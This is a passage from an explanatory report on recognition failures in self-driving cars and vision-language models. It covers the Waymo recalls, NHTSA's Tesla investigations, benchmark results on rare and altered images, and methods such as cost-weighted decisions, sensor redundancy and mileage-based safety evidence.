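Recognition failures are among the stated causes of the construction-zone recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in two groups. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs on a freeway and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the Bay Area events happened because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

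A construction zone is harder to recognise than a single object because no one part defines it. A detector can find every cone and still miss that together they close a lane. Cones on a freeway may stand 20 metres apart, which leaves room for a car to pass between them, so a planner that checks only for objects in its path can treat the closed lane as clear. To avoid this, the system has to interpret the cones as a lane closure. In Tempe, by contrast, the pedestrian's positions alone would have been enough to show the danger, even without a correct label.

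It also has to give that meaning enough weight. Suppose a slow truck is ahead and the lane beyond the cones is empty. If the planner puts too much weight on keeping away from the truck, it will rate driving through the gap between the cones as safer, even when the perception system has detected them.

Waymo's remedy covered both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Slowing down is sensible because it makes a later recognition error less dangerous. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned construction zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

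The problem then returned. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were creating a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred the cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall.

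These counts show that the June update hadn't eliminated such errors, but it's unclear whether it reduced their rate without knowing the number of freeway miles driven. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

A rolling roadblock, in which one or more police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, is a different kind of unfamiliar scene. Hogan, who describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, had never seen one before he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind because he assumed the police wanted him to. The Waymo may well have recognised the police cars and still found space to pass. It had to be able to infer the purpose of the manoeuvre, which no single vehicle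 or image shows.

### An officer's hand signal

The second recall of November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that it stopped completely at the stop line. The car had therefore detected the officer and recognised the signal.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

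AutoSpies concludes that the car forgot the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. This is a reasonable interpretation, but the published accounts don't show whether the software never stored the instruction, deleted it too soon, or gave more weight to the clear junction.

Memory matters more for hand signals than for stop signs and red lights, which stay in place or stay lit. An officer may raise a hand for only a second or two and expect drivers to wait until the next signal. Software that considers only what is currently visible will treat the instruction as over once the officer disappears from view. Ordinary tracking is meant to bridge short gaps and may not last long enough either. For example, two 12-metre buses crossing one behind the other at 5 metres a second would hide the officer for about five seconds.

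Most of the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. That rule would not work for an officer's stop signal, because the officer can let the car go at any moment. The software would instead have to keep the "stop" instruction until it detected a signal to go or had good evidence that the officer had stopped directing traffic.

The other vehicle was hidden too, and no classifier can label something the car's sensors can't detect. The planner could have treated the space behind the obstruction as possibly occupied. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

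### Investigations of Tesla's software

NHTSA has opened a wider investigation into traffic violations involving Tesla's driver assistance. When it opened, the investigation covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports of violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Chinese repost of a Xinhua report from October 2025. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle.

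These reports don't establish why the cars ran the lights. Some owners complained that FSD failed to recognise traffic lights correctly, and others said it did not stop fully on red. A car might miss the light, misjudge its colour, read the light for another lane, or detect everything correctly and drive on anyway. Any of these errors could lead to the same crash, so investigators would need a log of what the software detected and planned, like the one from Tempe, to tell them apart.

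NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation. At this stage, the agency assesses only whether there may be a defect, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. If it finds enough evidence that the problem may be real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. In October 2026, NHTSA was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones, but it had not yet decided whether to investigate. About 1,000 vehicles would be affected, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

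A separate investigation, into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility, has already reached the engineering stage and provides clearer evidence of missed objects. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it covers about 3.2 million cars and nine incidents, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. FSD is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust is obscuring the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

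When fog hides a vehicle, the planner receives no low score as a warning, as with the missed road signs that Rahman and colleagues studied. The warning has to come from something else, such as a measurement of how clear the image is. Tesla updated its visibility function after the pedestrian's death, but further analysis showed that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

Jalopnik blames Tesla's decision to rely on cameras without radar. Radar works well in fog and dust, so it would probably have detected some of the vehicles ahead, although the Tempe crash showed that a car can detect an obstacle and still hit it. The number of such crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

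## Have larger models trained on web data outgrown these errors?

Larger models have outgrown only some of these errors. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images label difficult photographs far better than most networks from 2018 and 2019. But they still do worse on objects that are rare on the web. When a picture shows a familiar object with something odd about it, they often describe the usual version.

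### Learning from captions

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from a fixed list of labels. ImageNet's standard training set has 1.28 million photographs and 1,000 labels, and the network represents each label only as a position in the list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million web pictures paired with the text that came with them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each, so that common subjects would not dominate the dataset.

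CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, and for each image the model has to pick out the right text from the whole batch:

loss(image i) = −ln [ exp(k × s(i,i)) / (exp(k × s(i,1)) + … + exp(k × s(i,N))) ]

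Here s(i,j) is the similarity of image i and text j, N is 32,768, and k is a multiplier that is also learned in training, up to a limit of 100. This is the same softmax and cross-entropy loss as before, with texts in place of labels. A second loss trains the model to match each text to the right image. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned much more slowly.

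To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer writes a short text for each label, such as "a photo of a bicycle", and CLIP assigns the label whose text is most similar to the image. It correctly labelled about 76% of ImageNet photographs without training on any of them, as many as the original ResNet-50.

The engineer can add a label just by writing another text. Suppose the image shows a shopping trolley, k is 100, and the similarities are as follows (the numbers are invented).

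| Text | Similarity | Confidence with three texts | Confidence with four texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Person | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Stop sign | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Shopping trolley | 0.30 | Not listed | 0.99 |

With only three texts, CLIP has the same problem as any softmax classifier and labels the trolley a bicycle with high confidence. Adding the fourth text fixes this, but someone has to think of trolleys in advance. Many newer vision-language models don't use a list because they connect an image network to a language model, which can generate the answer "a shopping trolley".

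CLIP also had a smaller gap between its accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on photographs from other sources, by up to 75% compared with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. When Radford and colleagues fitted a final layer to ImageNet's training photographs, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in odd positions, it fell by 3.8 points. A company that adapts a web-trained model to recordings from its own city could likewise see better test scores in that city and no improvement elsewhere.

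Radford and colleagues don't claim that CLIP solves distribution shift. It read only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a one-layer classifier working directly on the pixels. They found almost no images resembling these digits in its training data, and think that training on so many different images leaves few that are unfamiliar to CLIP but doesn't help it with those that are.

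### A set of hard photographs

ImageNet-A is useful for measuring progress because its photographs are difficult but unaltered. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the dataset's makers ran a ResNet-50 on photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, then discarded every one that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. After further checks by hand, they kept 7,500 photographs of 200 kinds of object.

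*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that DenseNet-121, an ImageNet-trained network that wasn't used to select the paper's test images, labelled only about 2% of them correctly. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks first trained on Instagram pictures and their hashtags. An ImageNet-trained ResNeXt labelled 10.2% of the same test images correctly, while the largest Instagram-trained one labelled 61.0% correctly. The second network was larger and was also trained on more pictures, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the data.

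*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) tested 962 models, and 801 of them still scored below 30% on ImageNet-A. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ImageNet scored close to zero on ImageNet-A, but above that level, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose quickly. So a large collection of available models can include some very good ones while most remain poor, and a developer who picks a small, fast model for a car may get one of the poor ones.

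A test built from one network's mistakes makes later networks look better than they are. Suppose two models each mislabel 100 of 1,000 photographs and share 50 of those errors. On the 100 photographs that the first model got wrong, the first model scores zero and the second scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall. This effect is probably small for ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 was not used to choose the photographs and still failed on nearly all of them, so the networks of 2019 shared most of these errors. A rise from 2% to 61% is real progress on the kinds of photograph that earlier networks got wrong.

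This progress is still on a narrow task, because the model only has to name an object, not find it in a street scene. Later models may also have trained on some of the test photographs, since these came from the web. Radford and colleagues checked 35 test collections for overlap with CLIP's training data and found that it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, but they didn't cover other models.

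Burgert and colleagues found that newer networks, including some trained on images and text, also depend less on small details. This should reduce errors caused by surface patterns, but a model that recognises a whole object can make a different mistake by treating the object as if it has all its usual parts when some are missing.

### Objects that are rare on the web

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's accuracy on an object depends on how often the object appeared in training. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 tests. For each concept, they searched five training collections, the largest with 400 million images, and counted the images in which both the caption and an image-tagging model indicated the concept was present. They then compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and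 24 image-generating models.

Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the count. Each tenfold increase in pictures of an object therefore added about the same number of points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

accuracy = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(number of pictures)

A model trained on a million pictures of bicycles and 1,000 of an unusual cargo tricycle might recognise bicycles 80% of the time and the tricycle 50% of the time. If the developers collected ten times as much data with the same mix, those scores might rise to 90% and 60%, leaving the tricycle still 30 points behind. The model would need a million pictures of the tricycle to recognise it 80% of the time.

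Things that are rare in the training data may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. CLIP was poor at telling apart aircraft variants and flower species, for example, which are rare but also similar to one another. Udandarao and colleagues ran two checks that make other explanations less likely. In one, they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. In the other, they used entirely artificial training data with a different mix of concepts. In both cases, models still tended to do better on concepts that appeared more often in training. This trend is an average over many concepts, so it can't be used to predict the score for any particular object.

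Collecting more web data is unlikely to change the mix of concepts much. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts that were rare in one dataset were usually rare in the others, even though different teams had gathered and filtered the datasets in different ways. They also built a test of rare concepts called *Let It Wag!*, and models trained on as many as two billion image-text pairs did significantly worse on it than on ordinary tests.

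Some road hazards are probably even rarer online than in traffic. People rarely photograph a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, and few would mention the angle in a caption.

### Backgrounds again

Web training has not removed the influence of backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on birds cut out of pictures and pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The table gives the percentage of birds that CLIP correctly labelled as waterbirds or land birds.

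| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Land bird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

A model trained in the same study on 12 million image-text pairs depended less on the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million. The training method can therefore matter more than the amount of data.

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) instead added noise to background features in ordinary photographs. For loggerhead turtles, accuracy fell by 74 points for ResNet-50 and 54 for CLIP, but only 31 for a conventionally trained vision transformer of the same type as CLIP's image network. The researchers chose this single label as an illustration, but it shows that CLIP isn't always less sensitive to such changes than a conventionally trained model.

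Images with pasted birds or added noise look artificial, so a team led by Wang (not the group that tested production cars) built CounterAnimals from real wildlife photographs in 2024. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal, each shown in both common surroundings and uncommon ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models do worse on the photographs with uncommon surroundings.

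Two later papers question how much of this drop comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) objects that the collection's makers used CLIP's own accuracy to sort the pictures into easy and hard sets. If they chose backgrounds on which CLIP did badly, the hard pictures may also differ in other ways, such as showing a smaller or half-hidden animal. The objection is a good one, so the pasted birds are clearer evidence, because the same birds appear on both backgrounds.

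### Reporting what is usual

The models described so far choose a label. Newer vision-language models can also answer questions about a picture, so researchers can check whether they use its details. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, giving a dog a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removing a row from a chessboard. They then asked five leading models of the time to count the legs, stripes or rows.

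All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers gave the number that would normally be right. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

When Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features from the models' image networks, it got the number of legs right 95.26% of the time. The error therefore arose later, when the language model turned those features into an answer. Similarly, in Motional's test car, the perception system detected a cyclist but the planner did not use that detection.

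Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Longer reasoning helped until accuracy peaked at about 40% on the questions in that part of the study. People with limited time scored from about 45% to 96%, so some of the pictures were not easy.

Later models do better on the same test, but by very different amounts. The first column of scores comes from Vo and colleagues, and the second comes from *Seed2.0*, ByteDance's presentation of its own models.

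| Developer | Model tested in 2025 | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sonnet 3.7: 16.6% | Claude Opus 4.5: 21.4% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini: 20.3% | GPT-5.2: 28.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 16.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 50.6% |
| ByteDance | Not tested | Seed2.0 Pro: 77.4% |

ByteDance has an interest in reporting a high score, and it may have averaged the questions differently. The test has also been public since 2025, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) provides a separate check on OpenAI's models. Accuracy on logos rose from 12.1% with GPT-4.1 to 33.1% with GPT-5.2, and accuracy on game boards rose from 0% to 35.7%. The improvement is real, but GPT-5.2 still gave the usual number for more than half the questions in each group.

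Poor counting in general doesn't explain these scores. In ByteDance's table, Claude Opus 4.5 gets 90.3% on CountBench, a test of counting objects in ordinary pictures.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 new pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject with the usual number of some part and with a different number, such as a car with four wheels and one with six. Most of the numbers are small, and the models chose from four answers.

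Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on the altered ones. The best model on altered pictures, Google's Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

The majority answer of 25 people was right on 97.5% of the altered pictures. Individuals may have done noticeably worse, because if each person were right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test. Switching it on in four models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, which closes little of the gap.

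Missing parts misled the models more often than extra ones. The models gave the usual number in 64% to 67% of cases when Alzahrani and colleagues had removed a part, such as one of an animal's four legs, and in 22% to 36% when they had added one. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. This suggests that recognising the whole object contributes to the error, though blurring can't entirely hide an animal whose legs are still sharp.

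Model size had mixed effects. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger versions usually did better within the families of freely available models they tested, except for Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues had found that larger versions did worse in two older families. In ByteDance's table, the smallest Seed2.0 model scores 58.4%, more than twice GPT-5.2's score. Training methods seem to matter at least as much as size here.

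### When a model reads the scene

The sign classifier in India misclassified a decorative board because the board had the colours and shape of a direction sign. A vision-language model could read the words on the board and recognise that it wasn't a direction sign. But a model that can read can also mislabel an object because of words in the image.

CLIP learned to read because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. A photograph of a shop called "The Bicycle" probably has "bicycle" in its caption, even if no bicycle is visible. Training rewards a high similarity between that image and its caption, and the loss does not distinguish a picture of a bicycle from a picture of the word "bicycle".

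In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a photo of a courier's bicycle has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a bicycle" and 0.22 to "a photo of a stop sign". With k at 100, CLIP gives "bicycle" a confidence of 0.98. If the word "STOP" printed on the courier's box raises the second similarity to 0.28, the confidence in "stop sign" becomes 0.88. This is one of the more believable ways for a model to mistake a bicycle for a stop sign.

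*From What to How* (2025) looked for such problems in a version of CLIP by examining which internal features had produced high scores for the wrong label. It found 21 kinds of failure that involved written words, 57 that involved misleading correlations, and more than 150 in which the label was ambiguous or a compound noun. These numbers don't measure how often each kind occurs.

Written words also affect models that answer questions. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to an altered picture, such as "Adidas" above the logo with four stripes, counting accuracy fell by another 2 to 6 points. Alzahrani and colleagues found almost no difference when they changed the name in the question instead, such as from "parrot" to "animal"; a model that already recognises the parrot gains little from being told its name.

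A car's vision system needs to read some of the text it encounters on the road. "Road closed" on a board across the lane is an instruction, but the same words on the side of a lorry carrying roadworks equipment may not be. The model has to work out which surface the text is on and who it is meant for.

### Vision-language models on the road

Vision-language models are attractive for driving because they can interpret a whole scene. Waymo's cars drove between cones that marked a closed lane. A model trained on text about roadworks might recognise the closure from the cones, signs and empty lane, without a training set for each arrangement.

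Published scores suggest this often works, but models still score well below people. ByteDance's table includes ODVBench, a set of questions posed while driving videos play, and TOMATO, a more general test of judging motion in video.

| | ODVBench | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.4% | 95.2% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 72.5% | 59.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.6% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.7% | 60.8% |

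Models score higher on still pictures. On RealWorldQA, a set of everyday photographs that includes views from vehicles, Seed2.0 Pro scores 86% and Gemini 3 Pro 84.7%. Their weakness with motion is a concern because most of what went wrong in Tempe involved where a person was heading. These averages don't separate rare road scenes from ordinary ones, and handling the rare ones is the main reason to put such a model in a car.

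The models are also slow. They produce answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, not counting the time needed to process the image, a ten-token answer takes 0.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. If the model first reasons for 1,000 tokens, that takes another 10 seconds, and the car travels about 139 metres. Alzahrani and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning. Using all of them would take nearly three minutes, and the car would travel more than two kilometres.

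Smaller models and faster chips shorten these times, but it is probably best to use a fast detector for anything that might require braking and the slower model for lasting conditions, such as a flooded lane or a construction zone. In Tempe, only 5.6 seconds passed between first detection and impact. Developers could also run large models on recordings after a drive to find rare objects for people to label. Speed matters less there, although automatic labels also contain errors, as seen in the very low score for riders in BDD100K.

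These models also sometimes report objects that aren't there. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Ye-Bin and colleagues (2024), who removed common objects from photographs and found that models often still reported them. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because these models tend to answer "yes". *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on altered pictures. On questions about whether an object was present, GPT-5 was right 57.7% of the time, and 65.0% when it could compare the altered picture with the original. The same comparison lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 62.3% to 54.2%.

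On a road, a model making the equivalent mistake might report a stop sign at a junction where a lorry has knocked the sign down, which could cause an unnecessary stop. It might also report a green light on a signal that has lost power, which could send the car into crossing traffic.

### Is the gap closing or moving?

These results can be read as evidence that larger models and image collections are reducing the errors. Good models now do well on ImageNet-A, which was once nearly impossible, and the score of Google's Gemini on the altered pictures tripled from one generation to the next. If so, models will also get better at recognising rare road scenes as they and their image collections grow.

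The other reading is that larger training collections move the errors to rarer cases. If a model needs 10,000 pictures of an object to recognise it reliably, a collection of 400 million is enough for objects that appear in at least one picture in 40,000. A collection ten times as large is enough for objects that appear in at least one in 400,000. The model would recognise many more objects, but it would be as unreliable as before on any that are rarer still.

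For naming objects, the second reading fits the evidence better. It also accounts for the progress cited for the first, since the photographs in ImageNet-A show 200 fairly common kinds of object. Developers can do better than the logarithmic trend by searching for particular rare objects, as Jiang and colleagues did with large vehicles, but they have to know which objects to look for.

Neither reading explains the errors on altered pictures. Dogs are among the most common animals on the web, and the models failed on five-legged dogs because nearly every dog they had learned from had four legs. Training on another billion ordinary photographs would only reinforce that expectation. Models could likewise learn to expect stop signs at junctions and riders on bicycles, and the remedy there is to train and test them on scenes where the usual answer is wrong.

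## What should be shown before such a system is allowed to drive?

The developer should show that dangerous errors are rare on the roads where the system will drive, and that the car stays safe when recognition fails. Average accuracy can't show either, because it treats every error as equally harmful. Regulators therefore rely on a mixture of road tests, written safety arguments and monitoring after approval. Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that a driverless car can meet a demanding standard, although it is still too short to draw firm conclusions about deaths.

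### The costs of different errors

Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.10 that there is a stop sign ahead, and that missing a real stop sign does 100 times as much harm as stopping needlessly. A system designed for accuracy would still drive on, because the most likely answer is that there is no sign.

| Action | Cost if there is a sign (probability 0.10) | Cost if there is no sign (probability 0.90) | Expected cost |
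|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Drive on | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Stopping is the better choice by a wide margin, although it will be unnecessary nine times out of ten. In general, the car should stop when

probability of a sign > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed stop)

With these losses, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. The rule depends on calibration because it treats the detector's confidence as a real probability. If only 0.5% of the cases the detector scores at 0.10 contain a sign, the expected loss from driving on is 0.5 and the car should not stop.

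Needless braking also causes crashes. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, reports that by May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking hard for no apparent reason. If a lorry is close behind, a needless stop might do 20 units of harm instead of 1. The expected harm of stopping is then 18, and driving on is better. Uber's engineers were also worried about needless braking when they delayed emergency braking in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

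The objection changes the costs but not the rule. It also leaves out a third option, easing off the accelerator until the camera gets a closer view. If easing off costs 0.5 when there is no sign and 5 when there is one, because the car then has to brake harder, its expected cost is 0.95. A planner that can choose a mild response can therefore act on an uncertain detection.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

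A car can avoid many objects without recognising them. Software can divide the space around the car into small cells. It marks the cells a lidar pulse passed through as free and the cell where the pulse bounced back as occupied, and leaves the cells behind that as unknown. The planner can then brake for occupied cells in the car's path, whatever object is in them. The software can also estimate how fast the object is moving by comparing successive measurements.

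This is the most direct protection against the error in the bicycle example. A detector might label a cyclist as a stop sign, but the cells containing the cyclist would still be occupied and moving.

Detecting obstacles by their geometry also has limits. Lidar may miss part of a thin chain, and only one or two of its beams may hit a piece of tyre 15 centimetres high at 60 metres. Steam and plastic bags can register as obstacles although a car can drive through them, so the car may again brake needlessly. The method also doesn't identify traffic rules. It treats a gap between two cones that close a lane as free space, and a roadside stop sign as just an obstacle outside the car's path.

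A network can also estimate occupied space from camera images, without lidar. But it learns to do this from training images, so it may be as likely to miss an unusual object as the detector that names objects.

### Backups that fail together

Suppose a detector misses a cyclist in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same cyclist in ten frames in a row is

0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 = 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion

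If a detector misses one cyclist in ten because of something that stays the same from frame to frame, such as a dark coat or an unusual bicycle, the chance of it missing a cyclist in all ten frames captured in a second is 10%. Missing a cyclist in all ten would be practically impossible if the misses were independent from one frame to the next.

Real errors are probably a mixture. Let s be the share of cyclists that the detector misses in every frame, and r its miss rate per frame for the others:

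P(missed in all ten frames) = s + (1 − s) × r¹⁰

If s is 5% and r is 5.3%, the detector still misses about 10% of cyclists in any single frame. Over ten frames the second term almost vanishes, but the first stays at 5% however many frames are added. A developer who reports only the miss rate per frame therefore leaves out s, the most important number.

The same reasoning applies to different sensors. Engineers also have to decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. The table uses invented error rates and treats errors as independent.

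| System | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 2% |
| Lidar alone | 5% | 3% |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Brake only if both do | 14.5% | 0.06% |

Adding a sensor can make misses more common if the software requires the sensors to agree before it registers an object. Different sensors are also less independent than they look. Heavy spray can blind a camera and weaken lidar returns at once, and a flaw in the software they share can affect both.

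In March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise attributed the crash to a faulty model that estimated where the back of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded the lidar data.

Maps help because their errors usually have different causes from a camera's. If a branch hides a stop sign, the map still lists it, and if a billboard shows a picture of one, the map has no sign there. But a map can't list a temporary sign at roadworks, and an old map can make the system ignore a sign that the camera read correctly, as may have happened in the Belgian test of Tesla's software. Letting the map add a stop is safer than letting it cancel one.

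### Letting several models vote

Engineers can also run several models on the same image and combine their answers. Gao and colleagues did this with three classifiers for German traffic signs, and scored them by the harm their errors might do. They gave each possible mix-up a severity of 0, 1 or 10; mistaking a 30 km/h limit for an 80 km/h limit scored 10. A model's risk score is its average severity over all test images.

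They measured each model's risk on half of the test images and gave safer models more weight. EfficientNetB0, the safest, got a weight of 0.573, VGG16 0.301 and AlexNet 0.126. They then tested the models on the other 6,315 images, alone and in combination.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.17% | 45 | 155 |
| VGG16 | 97.37% | 20 | 62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.13% | 17 | 27 |
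| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 |
| Average of the confidences | 98.32% | 14 | 47 |
| Weighted average of the confidences | 98.40% | 11 | 24 |

A simple majority vote of the three models made as many severe errors as the best model alone. The vote was at a disadvantage because the researchers used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate model, whenever all three disagreed. Weighting the votes for labels wouldn't help either, because EfficientNetB0 holds more than half of the weight and the other two could never outvote it.

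They can change the answer when the system averages confidences instead. Suppose the sign shows a limit of 20. EfficientNetB0 gives 0.55 to "70" and 0.45 to "20", while VGG16 gives 0.9 to "20" and AlexNet gives it 0.8. The weighted average for "20" is then

0.573 × 0.45 + 0.301 × 0.9 + 0.126 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63

and the system reads the sign correctly.

The drop from 17 severe errors to 11 is a difference of six images, so it may be partly due to chance. All three models were also trained on the same images, which gives them a common source of error. When Gao and colleagues attacked the models with a strong method that slightly alters the pixels, each lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy.

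The severity scores need closer scrutiny than the accuracy. Gao and colleagues give a severity score of 0 to misreading a stop sign as a general danger sign or as a sign to go right, yet a car that made either mistake would have no reason to stop at the line. Any cost-weighted measure depends on judgements like these, so a developer should publish them with the result.

### How many miles are enough?

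Testing on the road captures errors that nobody thought to list, but it takes a very long time to rule out rare ones. Suppose a car has a constant chance λ of a certain failure in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λn)

If the car has driven n miles without a failure, testers can rule out any λ that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where e^(−λn) = 0.05, so

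λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3/n

If a system drives a million miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three per million miles, but not that it is zero.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one death occurred along the way, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7 and the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

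Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so less than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches human drivers. Most comparisons therefore use injuries, although a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes could still be bad at avoiding fatal ones.

The formula also assumes that all miles are alike and that the car stays the same. A million miles on quiet suburban streets is weak evidence of how a car will drive in a city centre at night. When a company updates the software, the miles already driven are a record of the previous version. Waymo's August 2025 software release, which made its cars more likely to drive past stopped school buses, shows that an update can make a car worse in one situation while its record elsewhere looks fine.

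Developers can test recognition more quickly by counting encounters instead of miles. To show that a detector misses fewer than one cyclist in 10,000, they need to test it on 30,000 cyclists without a miss. They have to count each cyclist once, however many frames the cyclist appears in. The BDD100K videos contain 33,000 bicycle boxes but only 1,800 different bicycles. A perfect score on them would put the miss rate below 0.17%, but counting boxes would wrongly put the limit at 0.009%.

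Simulation can supply millions of rare encounters, but it can only test scenes that an engineer or a generator produces, and the simulated objects must resemble real ones in the features the network uses. The roadside detector that learned its texture from a video game passed every simulated test.

### What the standards ask for

Since mileage alone can't prove safety in advance, the main industry standards also require an argument that the system is safe. The older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a crashed computer. But a camera and a network can both work as designed and still label a cyclist as something else. ISO 21448 (2022), known as "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards and foreseeable misuse.

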